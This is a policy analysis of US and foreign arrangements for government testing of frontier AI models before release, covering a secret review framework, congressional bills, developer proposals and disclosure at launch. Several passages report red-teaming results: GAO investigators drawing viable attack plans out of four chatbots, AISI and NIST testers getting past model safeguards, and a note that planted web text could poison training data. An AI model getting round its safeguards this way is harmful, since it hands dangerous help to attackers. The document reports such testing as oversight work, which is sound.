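OpenAI was due to launch GPT-5.6 two weeks later. In a June 26 statement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and added, "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview". It had also given the government the names of the participating partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited preview "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, which followed on July 9, after 13 days of preview.

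De Mooy wrote in early August that there were roughly 100 approved organizations. The government had not published any criteria for choosing them.

The agencies met their deadline for the framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed to CBS News that it was final and that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details. The administration decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies may submit closed models, whose weights they do not release, for government review on agreed security terms. The framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release. It therefore has little bearing on Moonshot's Kimi K3 or other Chinese open-weight models, whose developers also have no reason to volunteer.

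Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. On September 1, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The group's view is that the government created the process without any legal authority (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The White House replied that national security tests may contain classified information. A spokesperson added that officials would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

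In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. The National Cyber Director's office refused all of it on October 30, and The Information made the refusal public on November 2 in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government still had to list what it was withholding. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), by the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes 30 records totaling 60 pages.

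One record is the seven-page framework, dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another is a draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24, which the government identified as its record on the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, dated from June 25 to September 17, that name trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The government withheld the messages partly because the names came from the companies' confidential customer lists.

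The earliest message is dated the day before OpenAI's limited preview began. The list doesn't name any company or model, so the link to GPT-5.6 is only an inference from the date. But officials were clearly approving partners about five weeks before the framework existed. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of November 6.

### Is this a license in practice?

Protect Democracy's complaint calls the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organization, makes the fullest case that the arrangement is a licensing system. It argues that the administration determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the company may release it, and that a government that does all of this is issuing licenses, whatever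 it calls them. Because this argument is about what the government does, Section 3(c) can't settle the matter.

The argument's first premise is that the export controls showed every developer that the government could take a leading model away from its customers without a new law. This premise is well supported, whether or not the government was right about Anthropic. The center concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

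The paper goes further, claiming that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests. But it identifies no request under the order that Anthropic had refused, and the controls took effect seven weeks before the framework. Its evidence of hostility is a separate dispute, in which the Defense Department has tried since February to have Anthropic designated a "supply chain risk". That dispute makes retaliation plausible but doesn't prove it.

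OpenAI's statements show that the government asked for a limited preview and that the company had planned something else, but not that it complied out of fear. The center is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic, and surely it had. But OpenAI could also have accepted a short delay to keep a large customer happy, or because its own staff thought it sensible to let defenders go first. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that companies in the framework want to be in the government's "good graces", which suggests a motive between enthusiasm and fear.

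The "green light" of July 8 is stronger evidence. When a company holds back a finished product until officials agree and launches it the next day, the officials' agreement has worked like a permit. The 28 messages clearing trusted partners also support this, and they became public only after the center had published its argument.

The last part of the argument is that a company can't show that officials applied the standards unfairly if nobody outside the process knows those standards. The center gives a hypothetical example in which the government lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but refuses the Democrats. It has no evidence of anything similar.

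The strongest argument against calling the process a licensing system is that releasing a model without approval remains lawful. Under a licensing system, releasing a model without a license is itself an offense. Officials who objected to a release would have to use some other power, such as export controls, and might have to defend its use in court. De Mooy, a critic of the process, points out that an executive order can't create new obligations unless it enforces powers that a statute already grants. The process also exempts open models, which a licensing system would have the most reason to cover because developers can't recall them. Companies were also letting the government test their models well before June 2026.

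The reply is legally correct, but a legal freedom is worth less when a company that uses it could lose its product for 19 days. "Pressured access" is probably a better description than "licensing". The government has less control than a licensing authority would, since it must rely on persuasion and on powers designed for other purposes. Developers also have less protection than license applicants usually do, because there is no published standard, firm deadline or right of appeal. The clearest test would be a developer launching a covered model despite an official objection, but no such launch has become public.

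### Which government tests first

Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

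A senior US official quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If AISI counts as a trusted partner, the request follows the sequence in Section 3, with the US government first. But nobody outside can check this against the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the framework's effect on sharing models with foreign governments among the unknowns.

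Anthropic had not given AISI its new Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of US organizations. It was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico report. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Henry de Zoete, AISI's head, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

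No statute obliges a developer to give AISI a model, so when an American official asked a company to wait, the institute had no legal right to access and the British government could do little except ask. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied Washington, and the administration reversed its position, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Telegraph broke the news on October 11. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the administration and both companies did not immediately comment.

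OpenAI was evidently sharing unreleased models with Britain again by November, since AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. That doesn't show whether American officials had access first.

### Legal powers in the EU and China

The European Union can legally require access to models, while Britain cannot. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents are not enough to determine whether it complies with the law, or when the Office wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. It may appoint independent experts to help. The Commission can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code, and must give its reasons and a deadline.

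The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

These powers are stronger than anything in Executive Order 14409, but they are poorly suited to testing before launch. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the AI Office would probably struggle to demand a model that its developer had not yet offered in Europe. The Act also does not require an official evaluation before release. In the terms used above, Article 92 is a power to demand access, mostly after release, and there is a separate power to restrict the model if the results are bad.

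China's system is closer to a license. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. A company whose service could shape public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. Although this is formally only a filing, in practice the Cyberspace Administration of China and its provincial offices test the service and may ask for changes, and companies wait for acceptance before releasing it.

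The Chinese review also covers different dangers. A 2024 technical standard called on companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The first group of risks concerned content that violates "core socialist values", and others covered discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights. A model could pass all of these tests and still be very good at breaking into networks. The measures also exempt models that companies develop but do not offer to the Chinese public, so they give officials no general right to examine a laboratory's most capable model.

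### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law requiring government tests before release. The bill that comes closest is the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced in the House on November 10. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to hand over information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

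The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and would look at chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, which is in substance a licensing requirement. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. De Mooy had argued for such a default in August, because without it officials can block a model by not finishing the review. The bill is before two House committees.

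Other bills address related problems. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach of the AI platform Hugging Face that July, days before the bill was introduced, began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

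The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers risk transparency, audits by private firms and incident reports. Its sponsors have not settled how far it would override state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from adding substantive obligations in those areas. Trahan's November 19 outline would keep state laws with stronger protections, but no bill text has followed.

In September, senators were discussing a broader measure that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate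 Commerce Committee, published her own principles in October, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

The administration may create some duties itself. On October 9, its new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later, the force put a Defense Department official in charge of designing the process, and the next day three federal agencies published voluntary incident practices, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, and must send Trump its recommendations within 120 days of its creation on October 4, or by February 1, 2027. Its vice chair,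 Scott Kupor, said in an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that he wants the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims for itself.

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its new members take their seats in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Overriding a veto of a testing bill would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, so it would need some Republican votes.

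## Arguments for and against government testing before release

People who want governments to test frontier models before release rely, roughly, on this argument:

1. A dangerous model can cause harm that nobody can undo after its release, above all if the developer has published the weights.
2. Tests can reveal the danger in time.
3. Governments have knowledge and facilities that developers lack.
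4. Developers' incentives make their own tests insufficient.
5. Delaying a release costs less than the harm that testing prevents.
6. Therefore governments should test the most capable models before release.

Two open questions are whether the test should be compulsory and whether officials should be allowed to block a model that fails it. *Check Before Launch* (2026), from the center-left think tank Third Way, argues for both, partly because developers can leave a voluntary scheme at any time. OpenAI wants a compulsory test but no power to block.

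### Harm that nobody can undo

Repairing or withdrawing a dangerous closed model doesn't reverse what users have already done with it. For example, it doesn't recover stolen files or stop the spread of a pathogen that the model helped someone make and release.

Once a model's weights are public, the developer can't stop further misuse. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only. Within two weeks someone had posted the weights publicly, and Meta could not retrieve the copies through takedown requests. The developer also can't see what people do with an open model, because it runs on their machines and leaves the developer no logs. The model can also become more dangerous after release, since users can train it further or give it better tools. The same problems arise if thieves publish a closed model's weights.

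The usual objection to testing open models before release is that one more changes little if similar ones are already available. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, makes a related point in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He writes that most open models compete on cost, control and response speed rather than at the frontier, and that they are useful for cybersecurity. The British and American finding that Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models at hacking fits this description. But Lehane also expects open models to increasingly approach today's frontier. The objection doesn't hold for the first open model that crosses a dangerous threshold, and identifying that model requires testing.

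### Is testing after release enough?

A more serious objection to testing closed models before release is that, if developers can repair them at any time, governments could test the finished product, with its real safeguards, after launch. The best evidence on this comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. In spring 2026 its staff covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The report became public on November 18, according to MeriTalk (2026).

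GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four showed some resistance, such as refusing requests, but investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. After consulting experts and visiting sites, GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, though IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that they contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps.

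The investigators ran only one test per chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO agreed with Anthropic that this was too few for statistical significance and that the results did not support comparisons among the four chatbots. A safeguard failure in a single test is compatible with a true failure rate as low as 2.5%, at 95% confidence, but it still shows that the safeguards can fail.

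A bigger problem is that, as Anthropic pointed out, GAO had not measured how much the chatbots added to what a person could find without them. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope. The tests therefore show that the safeguards let some information through, but not how much easier this made an attack.

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its policies. It said GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts behind those three. No outsider has verified those refusals, but if OpenAI is right, they support the case for testing after release, because investigators found a fault in a product already on sale and a later version fixed it.

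GAO tested in the spring, but in October Anthropic was still asking for more detail "so that we can reproduce the results", according to its letter, quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. In the meantime, any customer could have found the same weaknesses. A test before launch avoids this exposure if it finds the weaknesses.

Testing before release might not have found the problem GAO found. Most proposals for compulsory testing concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI, so a test built around those risks could miss a conventional bomb or a firearms attack on a substation. GAO's work is a good argument for continuing to test after release, but a rather weak one for testing only then.

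### Whether tests find the danger in time

Testing has had some clear successes. SecureBio found the weak DNA-screening refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra early enough for OpenAI to correct them before launch. SecureBio is private, but a government body could have run the same test. AISI has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

Critics answer that a test which misses something can be worse than no test, because customers, legislators and the developer become less careful once a model has official approval. The risk is real, especially when a small agency runs a short test, and it grows if officials announce only a pass or a fail. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would have developers publish the evaluators' findings and their own responses. Readers could then see what the evaluators had examined, though probably not in enough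 detail to judge a classified test.

A government can benefit from early access to a model even if it doesn't approve releases. A US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours, during an exercise with intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner had gone further, telling a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official cautioned that finding a weakness is different from being able to exploit it (AP's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026)), but either way the agencies learned what they needed to repair.

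### What governments can contribute

That exercise also supports the claim that governments have advantages developers lack, since no company could have directed the model at classified networks by itself. OpenAI lists other advantages, including secret intelligence, expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defense, and secure computing facilities, and concludes that no private company can replicate them.

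Employing such experts doesn't guarantee that the government can have them test a model in the month before its launch. The US center's budget is tiny for the work it would have to do. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's plan, points out that if a developer may launch whenever the center misses its deadline, the requirement is only as strong as the center's staff and tools allow.

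Supporters reply that Congress can pay for more capacity. OpenAI wants special hiring rules, competitive salaries and temporary government posts for researchers from industry. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, proposes a new laboratory under the Commerce Department. It would be a federally funded research and development center, which works for the government under contract and can recruit from the same pool as industry. Any of this would take time, and a testing requirement that took effect before the capacity existed would lead to long queues or superficial tests.

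Developers also worry that models could leak during testing. A version with its safeguards removed would be especially useful to a thief. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require anyone with access to such a version to have security proportionate to the damage a compromise could do. Testing on classified computers would add to the risk, because putting a model on them gives attackers another target.

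### Why developers' own tests may fall short

A developer that finds a problem late has to choose between delaying a product and launching it with a known fault. It earns the revenue from an early launch, while other people suffer most of the harm from a disaster. The developer can lose no more than the company is worth, but a biological attack might do more damage than that. So even a well-run developer has reason to spend less on testing than the public would want.

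Developers have other reasons to be careful. A serious accident could bring lawsuits, lost customers and harsh regulation, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra at some disadvantage to itself. Private evaluators can also check a company's work without government involvement. However, a company that picks its own evaluator may choose a lenient one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers.

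Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the most to lose from outside tests, largely accept the premise behind them. Anthropic writes in its framework that "Self-assessment is not enough", and OpenAI argues that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. These statements could be self-serving, since a government test would give a company some protection from political criticism, but they still make it harder for other developers to argue that their internal tests are enough.

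### The cost of delay

Whether a delay is worth its cost depends on several guesses multiplied together. Let *d* be the chance that a model has a dangerous ability or fault that its developer has missed, *t* the chance that the government's test finds it, and *a* the chance that someone then acts on the finding. Let *H* be the extra harm that would otherwise follow, and *C* the cost of the delay. Testing is worth the wait if

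*d* × *t* × *a* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a month's delay costs $500 million and the harm would come to $50 billion. If *d* is 5%, *t* is 50% and *a* is 80%, the test has a 2% chance of preventing the harm, so its expected benefit is $1 billion, twice the cost of the delay. If an understaffed agency finds only 20% of faults, the expected benefit falls to $400 million, which is less than the delay costs. Nobody has reliable values for these quantities, so people can do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about testing.

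A month is also a long time in an industry where OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. Developers can keep training the next model while officials test the current one, so a fixed wait would postpone each release but might not slow research. An open-ended wait would be much worse, because companies couldn't plan around it.

Delaying a release hurts cybersecurity defenders, among others. After the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives urged it to reverse the decision. They wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that it was dangerous to deprive defenders of the best tools without a good reason while adversaries were advancing. Their letter was about withdrawing models, but part of the reasoning also applies to late releases. Giving hospitals and utilities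 access before the public would address much of this concern, if officials choose those partners well.

Competition with China complicates the case for testing, because an American testing law would slow American companies and leave Chinese ones free to publish comparable models. A fixed one-month testing period seems unlikely to decide that competition by itself, particularly while the best closed American models are ahead. But the objection gets stronger as the gap narrows, and it would be strongest if customers switched to an untested Chinese model while waiting for a tested American one.

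A testing law could also protect large companies from small ones, because established developers can afford compliance departments. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would again accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The company's proposal weakens that charge because it would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Small companies would be exempt, even if their models were dangerous. Early access for selected partners is probably the greater threat to competition, since it gives them a better product than their rivals can buy.

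### The fear of political abuse

Turner Loesel, of the free-market James Madison Institute in Florida, gives the critics' case in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026). He grants that officials may begin with a sensible aim, but argues that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, and that each administration passes this power to the next. This year the government might require that a model not help build cyberweapons, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel's example is China's filing requirement, which he says grew into a licensing regime.

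American officials have already given people reason to worry by keeping information about AI testing from the public, though this is a lesser abuse than using a release decision to punish a company. In October 2024, about 40 researchers at an exercise run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. The results were never published. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that this was to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. In May 2026, the Commerce Department removed details of its new testing agreements from its website within a week of announcing them (Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026)).

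Loesel wants the US center to keep testing models on a voluntary basis, with developers sharing them a few weeks before release. Events since he wrote in May have weakened the case for that approach. Officials got OpenAI to limit a launch without any compulsory scheme, and a statute with published standards and a right of appeal could protect developers better than the present arrangement.

A bad statute could also make things worse. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), a critique of the June executive order in Just Security, warns that large companies and the White House will control the market together. On that view, making the process compulsory would only entrench that control. The risk of political abuse is a strong objection to a broad power to block models, but a much weaker one to a test whose criteria and time limit are fixed in advance, because such a test leaves officials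 less discretion.

### What the Constitution allows and what Congress would have to supply

Compulsory testing would need a statute, and Just Security expects that courts would quickly block any attempt to impose it without one. A vague grant of power might not be enough, because the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies need clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance.

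The First Amendment is another obstacle to government testing before release. American courts rarely permit prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down scandalous newspapers, though it accepted that the government might stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. In 1971, it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

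This doctrine protects AI models only if releasing one counts as speech, which is unsettled. The closest precedents concern encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that a licensing rule for exporting encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never issued a new ruling. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

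Model weights are less obviously speech, since people don't read them to learn what an author thinks. But researchers do study and share weights, so posting them resembles publishing more than selling access to a closed model does. A closed model's developer could instead argue that the model's outputs are speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to accept that argument at an early stage of a case against Character Technologies.

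If courts treated a release as speech, a rule about whether a model can take over a computer network would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a rule about the opinions it expresses. Judges might also demand the procedures that *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) required of film censors, who had to act within a short, fixed period, go to court to justify a ban, and get a prompt ruling. A test that led only to advice would be easier to defend than a license requirement, although a compulsory wait would still delay the release.

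Congress would therefore need to give a named agency the power to demand access, define which models the law covers, set a deadline and say what happens if the agency misses it. It would also have to protect trade secrets, provide an appeal and pay for the work. The definitions alone could take years. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there is still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

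### The proposals from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Federation of American Scientists

OpenAI published its blueprint on June 2, the day Trump signed the executive order. The blueprint would make the US center a permanent institution. Once the center had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. The center would examine capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a launch. If the center missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. Developers could also share a model with private testers before or during the government's review.

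Under the plan, developers could no longer refuse to take part, but one that ignored the advice would face little more than the embarrassment of having to publish its response. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, so the company would gain something in return. In September, Lehane added that a frontier safety law should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

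Anthropic's framework relies more on private evaluators and would give the government more power over a dangerous model. It would require large developers to engage an independent evaluator regularly, but would not tie each review to a launch. A government agency could eventually supplement or replace these evaluators. The agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic suggests several ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to go to court or to act only on listed violations rather than its own assessment of risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, went further toward government testing in a June essay and called for Trump's order to make tests compulsory, according to Axios.

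In October, Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting who can seek a suspension, after losing its best models for 19 days. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Imminent danger may also be hard to show before release, when nobody has yet used the model to hurt anyone.

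The Federation of American Scientists wants to fix the existing order. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it objects that no outside expert can catch the NSA director's mistakes in setting and applying the secret standard. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, since they have secure facilities and take no money from developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Under the proposal, NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does, so that a hospital or utility could tell whether it qualified.

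That would make it harder for officials to favor friends, and it could begin without waiting for a new agency. But the assessors, though independent of the developers, depend on government contracts, often with the agencies whose judgment they would be checking. The plan also keeps the order's narrow focus on cyber capabilities.

### Closed models and open weights

The case for government testing of closed models rests mainly on what governments know and on developers' weak incentives. Because developers can repair or withdraw these models, a test before release prevents only the harm that would occur before someone noticed the problem. That may be enough to justify a short test for biological weapons or major cyberattacks, where a few days of misuse could be disastrous. Most lesser faults can largely be left to tests after release, so a long delay to look for them is hard to justify.

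The argument for testing open-weight models before release rests mainly on the claims that release is irreversible and that tests can find the danger in time. Evaluators would have to test the model without safeguards and after further training. A month's delay would do little harm compared with a permanent mistake. But the free-speech objection is also strongest for open weights, and an American law couldn't compel a Chinese developer to wait before posting its weights.

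## What a developer should disclose at launch

The public learns from a government's test only what the government or the developer decides to publish. Disclosure is the information a developer gives others about its model, while access is permission to examine the model itself. For example, a company might disclose that its filters stopped 99% of attacks, and a tester with access could attack the filters and count the failures.

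If a developer discloses results without giving outsiders the access to check them, readers have to rely on its word. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, makes this complaint about the launch page for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on September 22, 2026. He finds the page clear and doesn't accuse Anthropic of dishonesty. But the page compares the model with Anthropic's own previous one, and he argues that nobody outside the company can check the comparison. This is slightly overstated, since customers can run both models on their own work, but they can't see how Anthropic has configured the model they are using or which tests it ran and didn't report.

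Unverified disclosure still has some value, because once a company has published a number, a later test can contradict it, and a regulator may be able to punish the company if the number is false.

### Who needs to know what

What a developer should disclose depends on the audience. A business customer needs to know what the product will refuse to do. For example, Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8. A security firm should know that before signing a contract, because its staff would mostly use the older model unless Anthropic gave them special access.

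A regulator needs enough detail to catch the company's mistakes, and that detail can include trade secrets and information that would help an attacker. The public has little use for it, but has an interest in knowing whether the model could help someone build a weapon and whether the company followed its own safety policy. Because regulators can receive information in confidence, a good reason for keeping something out of a public document often doesn't justify withholding it from a regulator that can protect it.

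### Computing power, size and architecture

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Several laws set thresholds for it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the laws in California and New York set their threshold at 10^26. A reader who knew the figure could check whether a law covers a model, estimate what the training cost, and track how fast the industry is growing.

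Developers treat the figure as a trade secret because it reveals other things. For the main training run of a language model, a common approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *C* is the compute, *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can calculate the third. If a company disclosed 10^26 operations and 500 billion weights, a rival could work out that it had trained on about 33 trillion tokens. The rival could then compare that with the model's scores to judge how efficient the company's methods were. The formula leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows the main run, which can also use a lot of compute.

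Publishing only the nearest power of ten would give rivals much less information and still show roughly how models are growing. It wouldn't show whether a model near a legal threshold had crossed it, so a regulator would need the exact number.

The number of weights also indicates who could run a copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, needs about a terabyte of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. This matters for open-weight models, but anyone who downloads one can see its size and architecture. The public can't do much with the size or architecture of a closed model, while a competitor could use both. Developers worry about copying. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic began stopping some customers from editing the model's earlier context, to make it harder to train a rival model on Opus 5.5's output. It seems reasonable to let a developer keep a closed model's architecture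 from the public if a regulator can see it.

### Training data

A good description of the training data would let authors see whether the developer had used their work, and let privacy regulators look for personal information. Researchers could check whether benchmark questions had leaked into training, and people assessing biological risk could see whether the developer had removed papers on dangerous pathogens.

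The two largest developers of closed models publish far less than that. The data and training section of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card describes the data in one sentence, as "diverse datasets" that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a paragraph that mentions public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. Anthropic also names its web crawler, ClaudeBot, so website owners can look for it in their server logs, but authors have no similar way to find out whether Anthropic obtained their books in a private dataset.

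Developers have a commercial reason to withhold details of their training data, since the choice and mixture of data is part of what makes one model better than another. They also have a legal reason, because the owners of listed sources could sue. That reason deserves little sympathy, as a company's wish to avoid lawsuits isn't a public interest. Security is a better reason, because attackers who knew which obscure websites would feed the next model could plant text there to corrupt it. But that only justifies withholding the exact list of sources. A developer could still publish the categories of data, their approximate shares and what it removed.

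### Capability scores

Developers willingly disclose capability scores because good scores help sell the model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems; 99% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test; and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test that Anthropic uses to assess the cyber capabilities of its own models. A perfect ExploitBench score is a selling point, but it is also evidence of danger. OpenAI included the score in the announcement but left it out of the model's separate safety overview.

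The test questions are worth withholding because published questions can end up in the next model's training data. That model may then score well only because it has memorized the answers. A few sample questions, the scoring method and the number of attempts would be enough for most readers to understand a score, though how far they can trust it also depends on who ran the test.

Readers also need to know which scores they can compare. OpenAI warns that scores in different system cards are generally not comparable, because it changes its policies, datasets and grading methods. Even its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. So a reader who wants to follow progress over several launches has to depend on the comparisons OpenAI chooses to make.

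### Dangerous-capability tests

Developers use tests for dangerous capabilities to rate a model, and the rating determines which safeguards it gets. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Publishing detailed test results would let a biologist outside the company check that judgment.

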